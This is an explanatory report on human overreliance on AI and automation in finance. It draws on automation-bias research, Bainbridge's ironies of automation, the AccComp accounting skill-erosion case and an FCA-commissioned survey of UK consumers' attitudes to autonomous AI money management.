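# Overreliance on AI and the felt loss of human control in automated finance

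## Reliance, control and risk: the ideas needed to compare the cases

Overreliance on AI means following an AI system, or leaving work to it, more than its accuracy on the task justifies. In finance, that work includes payments, trades, credit decisions and bookkeeping entries. An automated financial process is one in which software does all or part of such a task without a person deciding each step. Banks, investors and households now depend on many of these processes, and people who hand over the work often feel that they have lost control of their money. Their actual risk, however, may be higher or lower than before. The relevant research comes from engineers who studied automated plants, psychologists who studied how people judge risk and, more recently, experimenters who observe how people take advice from AI.

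### One payment, three arrangements

Suppose a small company owes a supplier £200 by Friday, and its bookkeeper uses an AI system. The system can simply suggest the payment. It reads the invoice, matches it to an order and proposes an amount, a date and an account number. The bookkeeper then logs in to the bank and types in the payment. She no longer has to find the invoice or remember when it is due, but she still handles every detail, and copying out the account number gives her a chance to notice if it isn't the usual one.

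The company might instead let the system prepare the payment and wait for the bookkeeper's approval. She now sees a line on a screen and presses a button. Because she no longer enters the details, she sees them only if she chooses to read them. This arrangement has a human in the loop, which means a person must approve, or can change, the system's output before it takes effect.

Or the system can pay by itself within set limits, such as up to £500 a payment and only to suppliers already on file. Software like this, which plans and carries out a series of actions towards a user's goal, is called an AI agent. The bookkeeper decides on the limits once. After that, nothing prompts her to check the £200 payment, and she will learn of a mistake from the bank statement or from a supplier who is still waiting for the money.

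Researchers have tested how UK consumers feel about roughly these three levels of autonomy. As autonomy increases, the bookkeeper gives up searching, then entering, then deciding, and with each task she loses a chance to notice an error. That loss may be worth accepting, because if the system makes far fewer mistakes than she does, the company can be better off even though nobody is checking its work.

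### Following a system too much or too little

People can go wrong in two opposite ways when using a system. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. The simplest scheme it found in that literature compares the system's recommendation with what the person then did.

| | The person follows the system | The person rejects or overrides it |
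|---|---|---|
| The system is right | Appropriate reliance: the correct payment goes out | Underreliance: the person blocks a correct payment |
| The system is wrong | Overreliance: the wrong payment goes out | Appropriate reliance: the person stops the error |

The table classifies single decisions in hindsight. When the bookkeeper approves something, she does not know which row she is in. If her system is right 999 times in 1,000 and she is right 99 times in 100, it is sensible for her to follow it habitually, but her decisions will still sometimes fall in the overreliance cell. The terms therefore need a broader sense when they describe how someone works over months. Overreliance then means following the system or delegating to it more than its accuracy warrants, and underreliance means rejecting or overriding a system that would have done better than the person.

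Final decisions can also hide what the advice changed. If the bookkeeper was already going to pay the wrong account and the system proposed the same one, the simple scheme counts this as overreliance, although the advice made no difference. For this reason, 20 of the 22 experiments recorded what people decided both before and after they saw the advice. A newer measure, introduced by Schemmer and colleagues in 2023, counts only the cases where the person and the system at first disagree. It separately measures how often people switch to correct advice and how often they keep their own answer when the advice is wrong.

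Reliance also differs from trust, because trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour. Raees and Papangelis point out that a person may have to rely on a system they distrust. A bank customer with no branch nearby may be in that position. Surveys of how people feel about AI are therefore weak evidence of what they do with it.

The experiments are also limited because 20 of the 22 used lay people or online crowd workers, often on tasks far from their expertise, and about a third of the studies used a simulated AI. All the schemes in the review also assume that the person receives advice and makes the final decision. This fits the bookkeeper who gets suggestions or approves payments, but it works much less well when an agent makes payments on its own. She then gets no advice to accept or reject, and overreliance means never looking at what the agent does.

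Two tendencies push people towards opposite corners of the table. The first, automation bias, is the tendency to accept a system's output and to overlook evidence against it or problems that it did not flag. The bookkeeper shows it when she approves a duplicate payment with the first one still visible on her screen, and again when a supplier's account number has changed and she takes the lack of a warning to mean that all is well. People do this partly to save effort and partly because they believe the machine is better at the job. Raees and Papangelis report that people who lack expertise in a task rely on AI more heavily as the task grows more complex. Most households choosing a mortgage or a pension are in this position.

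Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject advice from an algorithm that would be acceptable from a person. People often forgive a program's mistakes less readily than a colleague's, even when the program makes fewer. However, some experiments find the reverse, a preference for the algorithm. A person who is averse to algorithms can also be prone to automation bias. For example, the same person can refuse to let software choose an investment fund but never check their monthly direct debits.

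### Why supervisors lose the skill to step in

The best-known account of what happens to people who supervise machines is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which long predates today's AI. It deals mainly with industrial plants where computers had taken over routine operations and a human operator stood by in case of trouble. Bainbridge argues that designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks, mainly watching for faults and taking over when one occurs.

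Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level in a few smooth steps, while a beginner makes it swing around the target. A former expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a beginner again. Yet a takeover usually comes when something is already wrong and the process needs unusual handling, so the operator ought to be more skilled than average.

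Knowledge, like manual skill, fades when people don't use it often. Operators also need time to build a picture of what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to act the moment an alarm sounds doesn't have that time. Researchers now describe this operator as "out of the loop", meaning still supervising the process but no longer familiar enough with it to notice a fault or take over.

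Bainbridge drew on vigilance research going back to 1950 to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The same may be true of the bookkeeper who types in figures. If a company installed a computer because it decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, no person can check those decisions as they happen. The supervisor can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Automatic control may also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it is too large to correct.

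She concludes that the most successful systems, which hardly ever need a human, may need the greatest investment in human training. She also notes that the problem could be delayed, because the first people to supervise an automated plant used to run it by hand and still have skills that the next generation will lack. Her remedies include a short spell of manual control in each shift, practice on simulators, alarms that do not depend on anyone watching, and automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap.

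This five-page argument draws on earlier studies and experience in plants, with no experiment of its own. A payment queue also differs from a plant. A company can often hold its payments for an hour at little cost, whereas nobody can pause an aircraft in flight. But money sent to the wrong account may be very hard to get back. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, looked for the same problems in newer technology, including cloud computing. They found that machines had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained. Their cases were ones that somebody had thought worth reporting, so the cases cannot show how widespread the problem is.

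### Having control and feeling in control

Actual control over a financial process is the ability to notice a wrong action, stop it in time and correct it. Someone who spots a mistaken transfer within a minute but can neither halt nor recall it has little control. So does someone who is entitled to a refund but never reads their statement. Perceived control is how much of this ability a person believes they have. When people believe they have more control than they do, psychologists call this an illusion of control, a term from Ellen Langer's experiments in the 1970s.

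A person who approves payments can easily have less control than she feels she has. Suppose the bookkeeper's company grows to 10,000 payments a month, or about 480 each working day. If she gives each one 30 seconds, approving them takes four hours a day. If the system errs once in 1,000 payments, she sees a wrong one roughly every other day. This is close to the kind of monitoring that Bainbridge thought was impossible for people. The bookkeeper can refuse any payment and may feel firmly in charge, but she has little ability to notice which payments are wrong.

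The bookkeeper has a colleague at another firm, whose AI agent pays bills without human approval. That firm caps each payment at £500, holds it for two days so that staff can cancel it, and has an alarm for any new account number. The colleague may well feel uneasy about approving nothing, but he could still stop most serious mistakes before the money leaves. A human in the loop is one way to get actual control, but it can fail to provide any, as the bookkeeper's four hours of clicking show.

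People want control for reasons other than safety, which makes a felt loss of control harder to interpret. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night because otherwise the operators switched the process back to manual. She connected this with the value of skill to workers, which gives them status and the knowledge that they could take over if necessary. Without that skill, the job is dull but carries heavy responsibility. Someone who complains of losing control to a computer may be reporting a danger or a decline in the quality of their work life.

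### Why uncontrollable risks feel larger

Perceived risk is how likely and how bad a person judges a loss to be. Actual risk is the probability and size of losses, as estimated from records, tests or experiments. Two lines of research suggest that lack of control raises perceived risk, or at least makes people less willing to accept a given risk.

The engineer Chauncey Starr opened the subject in 1969 by using national accident records to compare the risk of death from various activities with their estimated benefits. He assumed that such records reveal which risks a society has decided to accept. The public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks "roughly 1000 times greater" than involuntary ones (Starr, quoted in Otway and Cohen, 1975, *Revealed Preferences*). On this view, a skier will accept a danger on the slopes that the same person would not accept from a power station.

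Otway and Cohen reanalyzed Starr's data and found that it did not support the factor of 1,000. Starr's line for involuntary risks rested on four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. He had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so the position of that point was arbitrary. When Otway and Cohen dropped it and fitted curves by computer, the lines for voluntary and involuntary risks crossed, which leaves no constant ratio between them. The inputs were also uncertain. Starr put the benefit of electricity at about $1,000 a head, but another defensible method gave about $100. Otway and Cohen disputed the number, but they still thought that personal control over the outcome, and the chance to avoid exposure altogether, play an important part in which risks people accept.

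In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked volunteers to rate 30 activities and technologies on nine scales, including how new, controllable and dreaded the risk was. The ratings fell into two broad dimensions. In Slovic's 1987 account, dread risk covers lack of control, catastrophic and fatal effects, a gut feeling of dread, and an uneven split of risks and benefits. Unknown risk covers effects that are new, delayed, hard to observe and poorly understood. An AI system that moves money without asking first would seem to rate high on both.

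Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the 1978 study in 2013 with 75 American adults. People ranked the 30 hazards in nearly the same order as in 1978 (the two rankings correlate at 0.83). Across the hazards, the less controllable a risk seemed, the more people dreaded it (a correlation of −0.70). Control and voluntariness also contributed more to the dread dimension than they had in 1978. Nuclear power scored 64 for perceived risk and motor vehicles 50, although cars kill and injure far more people every year. On a scale from 1 (uncontrollable) to 7 (controllable), nuclear power scored 2.2 and motor vehicles 4.4.

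Lack of control alone does not frighten people, though. The same participants gave X-rays and bicycles an identical perceived risk of 20, but rated X-rays much less controllable (3.5 against 5.4).

This line of work also faces a statistical objection. Researchers usually average everyone's ratings of each hazard, such as nuclear power or bicycles, and then correlate the averages, which removes the disagreement between individuals. Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007), in *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm*, point out that this averaging inflates the links between the dimensions and perceived risk. Sjöberg (2000), in *Factors in Risk Perception*, reports that Slovic's approach explains only around 20% of the variance in the raw data. Sjöberg later found that novelty in particular has little explanatory power, so the newness of AI may explain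 less of the public's unease than one would guess.

The findings may also not fully apply to finance, because these participants were judging the risk of death. Fox-Glassman and Weber do mention financial decisions among the topics to which later researchers applied the two dimensions. It seems safe to conclude only that a payment a customer did not choose to automate and cannot stop will probably feel riskier to many people than the same payment made by hand. The strength of that feeling will vary a great deal between customers, and it does not measure how often errors occur.

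### Expected loss and the worst month

Actual risk needs a calculation, and a simple one goes a long way:

expected loss = n × p × (1 − d) × L

Here n is the number of actions in a period, p is the error rate, d is the share of errors that someone catches before they do damage, and L is the average loss from an error that gets through. The formula has no term for perceived control, but actual control affects both d and L, since noticing and stopping errors raises d and correcting them afterwards lowers L.

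Take the company with 10,000 payments a month and compare a team of clerks with an automated system. The figures are invented.

| | By hand | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| Payments a month (n) | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Error rate (p) | 1% | 0.1% |
| Errors a month | 100 | 10 |
| Share of errors caught (d) | 50% | 10% |
| Errors that get through | 50 | 9 |
| Average loss per error (L) | £200 | £200 |
| Expected monthly loss | £10,000 | £1,800 |

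The drop in d from 50% to 10% reflects Bainbridge's argument, since errors are now rarer and the people looking for them are out of practice. If the staff still caught half of the errors, the automated loss would be £1,000, so poorer checking costs the company £800 a month. Even so, the company is £8,200 a month better off than it was with the clerks. A manager who looked only at the drop in d would wrongly conclude that automation had made the payments more dangerous.

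The automated system's advantage is smaller than the error rates alone suggest. If only 10% of its errors are caught, it costs as much as the clerks once its error rate reaches about 0.56%, which is little more than half of theirs.

So far the calculation treats errors as separate accidents, which is reasonable for clerks. One mistypes a digit, and another pays a bill twice. But a single piece of software handles all the automated payments, and one fault in it, such as an update that pairs each supplier with the next supplier's account number, can spoil all 10,000 at once. At £200 each, that costs £2 million. If q is the probability of such a fault in any one month, then

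expected automated loss = £1,800 + q × £2,000,000

Automation stays cheaper on average only while this total is below £10,000, so q must be below £8,200 ÷ £2,000,000, or about 0.41%. That is roughly one such month every 20 years.

Automation also changes how losses are distributed, which the average does not show. If the clerks' errors are independent, a month in which 80 get through, at a cost of £16,000, should happen less than once in a thousand years. With the software, nearly every month costs about £1,800, but a very rare one costs as much as 200 ordinary months of work by hand. People catch a smaller share of the errors and the average loss falls, but the worst case is far larger. A company with £500,000 in reserve would not survive that month, so the lower average is not a good enough reason for it to automate. The dread of catastrophe that Slovic described is reasonable here, even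 if people are poor judges of how likely the catastrophe is.

Experience does little to help them make that judgement. Suppose the true probability of the shared fault is 0.82% a month, twice the break-even level. The company would still have about a 74% chance of going three years without one, and by then everybody would be at ease with the system. The company would need about 60 years without a fault to show from its own record, with 95% confidence, that the probability is below 0.41% a month. Estimates have to come from deliberate tests, from the records of many firms, and from engineers who trace how a fault could spread.

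It is easier to reduce the cost of the fault than to measure its probability. If someone notices after 500 payments and halts the run, the loss is £100,000 instead of £2 million, and automation remains cheaper on average up to a fault probability of 8.2% a month. A rule in the bank's software that blocks further payments after the first 500 in a day would have the same effect without anyone having to watch.

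## An accounting firm that lost the skill its software had taken over

In 2015, managers at a Finnish accounting firm replaced software that had worked almost perfectly for years, and the accountants found that they could no longer do the work with confidence. A rule that halts a payment run when software goes wrong would not have helped, because the trouble did not come from a malfunction. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) first described the case, and *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) followed with a longer study. Both papers hide the firm's identity, and the second calls it AccComp. The firm has nearly 1,000 employees and does the accounts of other companies, including energy producers with a great deal of equipment.

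### What the software did

Fixed assets are things a company keeps for years, such as machinery, buildings and cars. Accountants record their loss of value as depreciation. In Finland the accounts and the tax return often show different depreciation for the same asset. Suppose a company buys a machine for €100,000 and plans to write off €10,000 a year, but claims €25,000 for tax in the first year. An accountant has to record the €15,000 difference, allocate it correctly and track it in later years. Otherwise the mismatch grows and becomes hard to trace. The law changes often and gives little practical guidance, so accountants learn mostly by working through cases.

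AccComp bought a specialised program for this work in 2008 and used it for seven years (more than a decade, according to the 2018 paper). An accountant entered the price of each asset and a depreciation method. The program then calculated the depreciation, allocated the differences and produced a report laid out like the official tax form. It also supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. The vendor updated the program whenever the law changed.

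The accountants still had to enter the data, keep up with tax law and check the reports, for which they were legally responsible. They could press a key to see the steps behind a figure, and one accountant, the "key user", went to outside training and taught the others. So AccComp had human review, explanations and training, which are common remedies for overreliance.

### How attention and skill declined together

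The researchers discovered the skill loss by accident. In November 2016 they interviewed 13 AccComp employees about automation in general, and three experienced accountants mentioned struggling with fixed assets. By September 2020 the team had held 25 interviews with 16 people, including two managers at the software vendor. Nobody had tested the accountants' skills before or while the firm used the software, so the account of how those skills declined is based on memory.

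Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the decline as a loop that starts with a tedious task. People can make the task easier by slowly getting good at it or by handing it to software, which helps at once. AccComp's software made fewer errors than the accountants had, and queries from the tax office became rare. With no bad results to worry about, the accountants paid less attention.

The study divides that attention into three parts. Activity awareness is knowing what steps the process goes through, from doing them or watching the software do them. The accountants could have maintained this with the explanation key, but they rarely pressed it. Competence maintenance is keeping up with the field, which here meant tax law. One accountant often tuned out during internal training because the software would take care of any changes. Output assessment is checking the result before it leaves the office.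 The accountants began sending reports to the tax agency without checking them, and one of them pasted the software's suggested answers into her replies without much thought.

As the staff paid less attention, they got less practice, which made the software's work harder for them to check. Someone who no longer knows how a depreciation figure is calculated can see that the box on the form contains a number, but not whether the number is right. Trusting the software is then easier than relearning the subject, so people rely on it more and pay even less attention.

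A second loop involved management. The software saved time and caused no visible harm, so managers saw no reason to require training for anyone but the key user. They never assessed the other accountants' knowledge of fixed assets.

The researchers add that people can leave all the calculations to software and still examine closely what it does. A firm can therefore try to break the loop by keeping its staff attentive, without giving up the software. This is difficult, because AccComp had given its staff the means to stay attentive and they had no pressing reason to use them.

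### When anyone noticed

Hardly anyone worried while the software ran. One accountant told the researchers that she had had "no worries whatsoever", and another said there was no danger because the system worked. Their sense of control was an illusion, since they could hardly have noticed a wrong figure, but it did AccComp very little harm as long as the software was right.

The firm lost the software after senior managers decided in 2015 to move everything to one central accounting system, which had no functions for fixed assets. The accountants had to go back to spreadsheets. They had submitted requests for the new system, but could not ask for functions they did not know the old one performed. One of these was allocating the depreciation differences, which an accountant recalled the planners had left out as a "luxury feature". The key user, unhappy with the decision, resigned soon afterwards.

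Some months later, the tax agency and clients began asking why figures in the balance sheets did not match. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2018) report that nobody had allocated the differences for two years. One client asked how it could trust the firm's numbers, and an accountant believed AccComp would have faced sanctions if it had not corrected them.

Forgetting explains only part of this. One of the accountants had never handled fixed assets before the software arrived, so she had no manual skill to lose. The managers had also planned the change without knowing what the old program did, so even a well-practised accountant might have missed a step that everyone assumed was still automatic. The case is better evidence of the firm's dependence on the software than of any one person's decline in skill.

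To regain the skill, the accountants studied tax law and the old software's manual, and they extracted spreadsheets from the program to work out how it had calculated its figures. AccComp hired the vendor's consultants for the difficult cases. It also ran workshops, had the accountants write their own manuals and made outside training compulsory. By mid-2017 the accountants' skills were clearly improving. One accountant, who had handled fixed assets on the side, now spent most of her time on them and disliked the change. Her manager was also frustrated by the loss of the software, but thought the episode might be "a good return to the roots".

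Only four of the people interviewed had experienced the loss of skill themselves. The researchers later showed their model to four practitioners at two other accounting companies, who found it convincing. This suggests that people in the trade recognise the problem, but it doesn't show how common the problem is. The software also followed fixed rules, so it always treated the same asset the same way. Generative AI can give different answers to the same question and can produce fluent text that is wrong. Its users may encounter errors more often than AccComp's accountants did, which could keep them alert. That depends on the first step of the loop, in which good output lowers attention.

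### Whether better AI makes people try less

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested that step on 181 professional recruiters. Each spent about an hour reading 44 job applications and deciding which candidates were good enough at mathematics to interview. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. The recruiters worked with a perfect AI, one that was right about 85% of the time, one that was right about 75% of the time, or no AI. Those with an AI knew how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were for practice, and only the remaining 32 counted.

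| | No AI | AI right 75% of the time | AI right 85% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per application | 20 seconds | about 30 seconds | about 19 seconds |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% |

Recruiters with the better AI spent about as long on each application as those with no AI, while the worse AI led recruiters to spend much longer. The one-point gap in correct decisions could easily be due to chance. Dell'Acqua also used a ten-point score that accounted for recruiters' confidence. The group with the worse AI scored about 0.2 points higher on that measure, a difference at the edge of statistical significance.

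Dell'Acqua offers a model of why people might put in less effort when a machine can give them an answer. In it, a recruiter can accept the machine's answer or work out her own. If a correct answer is worth ten times the effort to her, she should make the effort only when she thinks the machine has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. The better the machine, the less often she will think so. AccComp's accountants almost never had that much doubt about their software, so each of them may have been acting sensibly while the firm lost its knowledge.

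The model also predicts that a better machine can lead to worse joint decisions, but this prediction rests on the assumption that people who make the effort are always right. The recruiters without AI were right 72% of the time. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the better AI would have scored 85% on its own, while the recruiters using it scored about 74%. They lost about 11 points by overriding it. This is underreliance by the definitions used here, although the experiment is best known as a warning about overreliance.

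Collins also notes that the two groups read different descriptions of their AI. The better AI was said to have performed "very well" and the worse one "well", so the wording may have mattered more than the percentages. Collins doubts that a repeat of the experiment would find the difference in accuracy, but is more hopeful about the difference in time. An hour's work is long enough to show a change in effort but too short to show the loss of a skill.

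*AI and ethics* (2024), from ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, nonetheless retells the experiment as a warning to finance teams. It rejects using a less reliable AI to keep people alert, since financial reporting leaves no room for errors. In the same article, Shaun Taylor, a regional chief financial officer at Standard Chartered, recommends that teams maintain basic controls such as reconciling accounts and matching transactions to invoices. That seems the better lesson, because those checks will catch some errors however attentive people feel.

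### Skill loss with generative AI

Researchers looked for skill loss in finance work before generative AI. Some of the studies of auditors that Rinta-Kahila and colleagues reviewed in 2018 linked long use of computerised decision aids to weaker professional knowledge. Research on the large software systems that companies use to run their operations did not always find skill loss, and in one study employees lost none.

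Studies outside accounting suggest how generative AI might add to the problem, most clearly for people who are still learning. *Brainrot* (2026) reports an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice software engineers. Those with access to AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, especially if they used the AI passively. They were not significantly more efficient. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports a similar result for high-school students, who did better at mathematics while practising with unrestricted AI but worse than other students once they had to work without it. A tutoring version that guided them step by step largely avoided the harm. The same review cites another experiment that found no later loss of skill, so the outcome seems to depend on the task and on how people use the help. A trainee accountant who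 lets AI prepare every reconciliation would be much like the AccComp employee who never learned to handle fixed assets by hand.

The evidence is thinner for experienced professionals. The most discussed study found that doctors working without AI detected growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the study covered only 19 doctors, that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and that other measures of the doctors' performance did not fall significantly.

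Interviews and surveys have found something closer to the complacency at AccComp. In *Resume-ing Control* (2026), recruiters who used generative AI said they were reluctant to read applications themselves, and some junior ones feared that they could not do parts of the job without it, whereas nobody at AccComp was worried. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) summarises a survey by Microsoft researchers in which workers with more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking. The survey relied on the workers' own reports, however, and it may be reasonable to think less about a task that the AI does well.

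### When losing a skill does no harm

One can argue that forgetting how to do fixed-asset accounting rarely matters, like forgetting how to change gear after switching to an automatic car. AccComp's accounting manager thought that margins in outsourced accounting were too thin for manual work. In *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (Rinta-Kahila, 2024), he still considers the software highly beneficial and blames his team's complacency for the trouble. He may be right about the benefit, since seven years of saved work could well outweigh a difficult recovery, but the researchers did not add up the costs. In an interview for iTnews' *AI and skillsets*, Rinta-Kahila accepts that people will depend on technology and asks which skills they should keep, giving airline pilots as an example.

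The argument holds only if the tool is dependable and will stay available, or if there is a fallback that works without it. AccComp's tool was dependable, but the firm's managers took it away. A vendor could do the same by closing down or raising its price.

A fallback has to begin with a written list of everything the software does, because staff cannot take over a step they don't know about. At least two people should be able to do the work unaided, since AccComp had concentrated its knowledge in one person, who left. They could be outside consultants, if the firm can still hire them after it drops the software. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (Di Santi and Florida, 2026) proposes regular "AI-off" tests, in which people do the task without help and the organisation tracks their scores. For example, an accountant whose score falls from 90% to 80% in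 two years is losing five points a year. The paper tries its measures only in a computer simulation, but a firm could easily run such a test. The test should include rare cases, such as scrapping an asset, because people are most likely to forget those.

The firm also needs a check independent of the software. Someone who regularly compared the balance sheet with the tax figures might have found AccComp's missing allocations before the clients did. Before switching systems, the firm can run the old and new ones side by side for a full reporting cycle, and it can keep access to the old records.

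How much skill staff need to keep depends on how quickly they would have to take over if the software failed. AccComp had months to relearn its work, with help from consultants. A bank whose payment software stops may have only a few hours, so its staff have to be in practice already.

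## What UK consumers fear when AI manages their money

Unlike AccComp's accountants, who relied on their software completely and did not worry about it, most people in the UK don't use AI for their finances and worry about it a good deal. In April 2026 the research company Yonder surveyed 5,026 adults for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat their customers. Yonder's *AI Consumer Research* supplied evidence for a review of AI in everyday finance that Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, published that July. When surveyed, about one adult in six used AI for some financial task, mostly to summarise information or suggest what to do.

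### Five services at three levels of autonomy

Yonder drew its respondents from an online panel, with quotas for age, region, internet ability and other characteristics. Each person read about three versions of one imaginary service, picked at random from five.

For moving money between accounts, the first version was an AI that watches the customer's bank accounts, warns that a bill may exceed the balance and suggests what to do, leaving the customer to do it. In the second version, the AI can move the money, but only if the customer approves each transfer. In the third, it moves money on its own under rules the customer has set, and reports afterwards. After each version, people said how likely they would be to use the service if it were available now.

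| Would definitely or probably use it | AI suggests | AI acts with permission each time | AI acts alone within set rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five services | 36% | 30% | 20% |
| Moving money between accounts | 24% | 21% | 16% |
| Switching financial products | 39% | 31% | 21% |
| Managing insurance | 46% | 39% | 24% |
| Borrowing and credit | 35% | 31% | 21% |
| Saving and investing | 34% | 28% | 20% |

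Consumers are less willing to let AI manage their money as it becomes more autonomous. Their willingness drops by 10 points when they give up final approval, compared with 6 points when they give up carrying out the action.

Moving money is the least popular service in every version. Yonder's heading links this to the AI's direct control over the money, but the table supports that only weakly. The service is far behind the others even in the first version, where the AI cannot move anything. It loses only 8 points between the first version and the third, while insurance loses 22. People may see less to gain from an AI that watches their balance, or they may dislike it reading their accounts. When Yonder asked about the main barriers to using AI for money, 59% of people put distrust of what it would do with their data in their top three, and 42% said they could manage without outside help.

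Everyone saw the three versions in the same order, which makes the size of the fall uncertain. People who read them in a row can tell that they differ in autonomy, and may rate the later ones lower to be consistent. Others may repeat their first answer, which would hide part of a real fall. Yonder could have avoided both problems by showing each person a single version. The order cannot have affected answers to the first version, so the differences between services in that column are the most reliable figures in the table. About 1,000 people rated each service, so the 22-point gap between insurance and moving money is much too large to be chance.

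These answers are also about hypothetical products, and they are not quite consistent. 20% of people said they would use an AI that manages their money on its own, but only 13% said they would give an AI real-time access to their banking and financial data, and 70% said they would not. Such a service would need that sort of access, so at least 7% accepted the service without agreeing to the access. Real take-up could be well below 20%, or above it if the services worked well and came from a bank people already used.

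### How much of the worry is about control

Yonder also asked people to rate, on a seven-point scale, their concern about 12 possible effects of wider AI use in finance. It counted anyone who chose 5, 6 or 7 as highly concerned, and 59% were highly concerned about losing control over their money.

Although 59% is a majority, this worry ranked only joint eighth of 12. Misuse of personal data came first (68%), followed by being left unprotected if something goes wrong (67%) and a few large companies gaining too much power over people's finances (65%). Mistakes that cost money stood at 62%. Eleven of the 12 worries fell between 55% and 68%, which looks more like a general wariness of AI in finance than a set of distinct fears. The question did not specify how much the AI would be allowed to do, so some of the 59% may have had in mind an AI that empties their account, and others one that repeatedly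 reminds them about their spending.

People's expectations of each version of a service are more informative. For eight effects, Yonder subtracted the share of people who expected harm from the share who expected a benefit. It then estimated how strongly each expectation was associated with willingness to use the service. The eight estimates add up to 100%, so an effect of average importance would score 12.5%.

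| Expected effect | Benefit minus harm: AI suggests | Benefit minus harm: AI acts alone | Importance: AI suggests | Importance: AI acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saves time | +25 | +14 | 16.0% (1st) | 11.6% (7th) |
| Less stress | +10 | −13 | 13.5% (2nd) | 15.0% (1st) |
| Saves money | +32 | +12 | 13.3% (3rd) | 12.0% (5th) |
| Better decisions | +29 | +3 | 13.2% (4th) | 12.2% (4th) |
| Easier to manage finances | +31 | +6 | 12.8% (5th) | 10.5% (8th) |
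| More knowledge of own finances | +21 | −8 | 11.8% (6th) | 11.7% (6th) |
| Fewer mistakes | +20 | −13 | 10.1% (7th) | 13.7% (2nd) |
| Lower risk of scams | −6 | −19 | 9.4% (8th) | 13.5% (3rd) |

Saving time matters most when the AI only makes suggestions, but it ranks seventh when the AI acts alone, behind less stress, fewer mistakes and protection from scams, which rank highest. Yonder concludes that people see an AI that makes suggestions as a convenience, but want reassurance from one that acts without them. That is plausible, but the ranks exaggerate the change. All the shares in the last column lie between 10.5% and 15.0%. The method also finds only associations, and someone who likes the idea of an AI assistant will probably expect most of the benefits at once.

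The expectations themselves change much more. On balance, people think an AI that suggests would reduce mistakes (+20) and one that acts alone would increase them (−13). This third version doesn't describe the AI as less accurate, but it removes the customer's chance to catch errors, so it is reasonable to expect more of them to get through. The score has already dropped to +6 in the second version, where the customer still approves everything. People seem to doubt that approving the AI's actions protects them as well as doing the job themselves, and the bookkeeper's case suggests they are right.

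The scores measure perceived risk and do not show whether people would lose more money if AI managed it. Yonder gave respondents no error rate for the AI and did not ask how often they miss a bill or overpay for insurance themselves.

### Protection that does not exist

Part of having control is being able to correct a mistake. If a regulated adviser recommends an unsuitable investment, the customer can complain, the firm must consider the complaint fairly, and the customer can then go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini are outside this system. *When The Chatbot Becomes The Adviser* (2026), an article by the Gibraltar law firm Hassans, gives the example of someone who asks whether to overpay a mortgage or top up a pension. A regulated firm's answer could count as advice and give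 the customer a route to redress, but generally nobody is answerable for the same answer from a chatbot.

Yonder asked people what they could do if something went wrong after they had used such a chatbot for advice on investments.

| | Everyone | People who have used AI | People who use AI for their finances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: neither of the formal routes applies | 40% | 43% | 39% |
| Wrong: believed in at least one of them | 21% | 24% | 41% |
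| Did not know | 39% | 33% | 20% |

People who use AI for their finances are no better informed than other people. They are about half as likely to say they don't know, and about twice as likely to believe in a protection that does not exist. This false belief is an illusion of control over what happens after a loss. It could encourage overreliance, because people who expect compensation have less reason to check the advice. Yonder did not test whether they check less.

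The public has good reason to fear being left unprotected when the adviser is a chatbot. Yet many participants in the eight focus groups the FCA held before the survey assumed that safeguards were already in place. Mills (2026), in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, calls the resulting danger "unprotected reliance".

Mills notes that general consumer law may sometimes provide redress where the FCA's rules do not apply, so a customer might still have a case in court. Lawyers also disagree about where those rules stop. The FCA holds that people who use general-purpose AI are not receiving regulated advice, but Fatchett (2026), in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, argues that this position deserves serious scrutiny. The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told a parliamentary committee in October 2026 that the boundary may eventually have to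 move, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). For now, someone who loses money on a chatbot's suggestion cannot count on help from the ombudsman.

### The regular users who worry least

Yonder divided people who use AI at least once a month into two groups. "Critical" users do not trust AI to admit when it doesn't know something or to avoid misleading them. "Uncritical" users do. The uncritical group makes up 21% of all consumers.

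| | Everyone | Critical regular users | Uncritical regular users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly concerned about losing control over their money | 59% | 57% | 42% |
| Would use AI that acts alone | 20% | 21% | 51% |
| Think AI gives reliable financial information or advice | 26% | 27% | 63% |
| Believe they could complain about a chatbot's advice | 21% | 18% | 39% |

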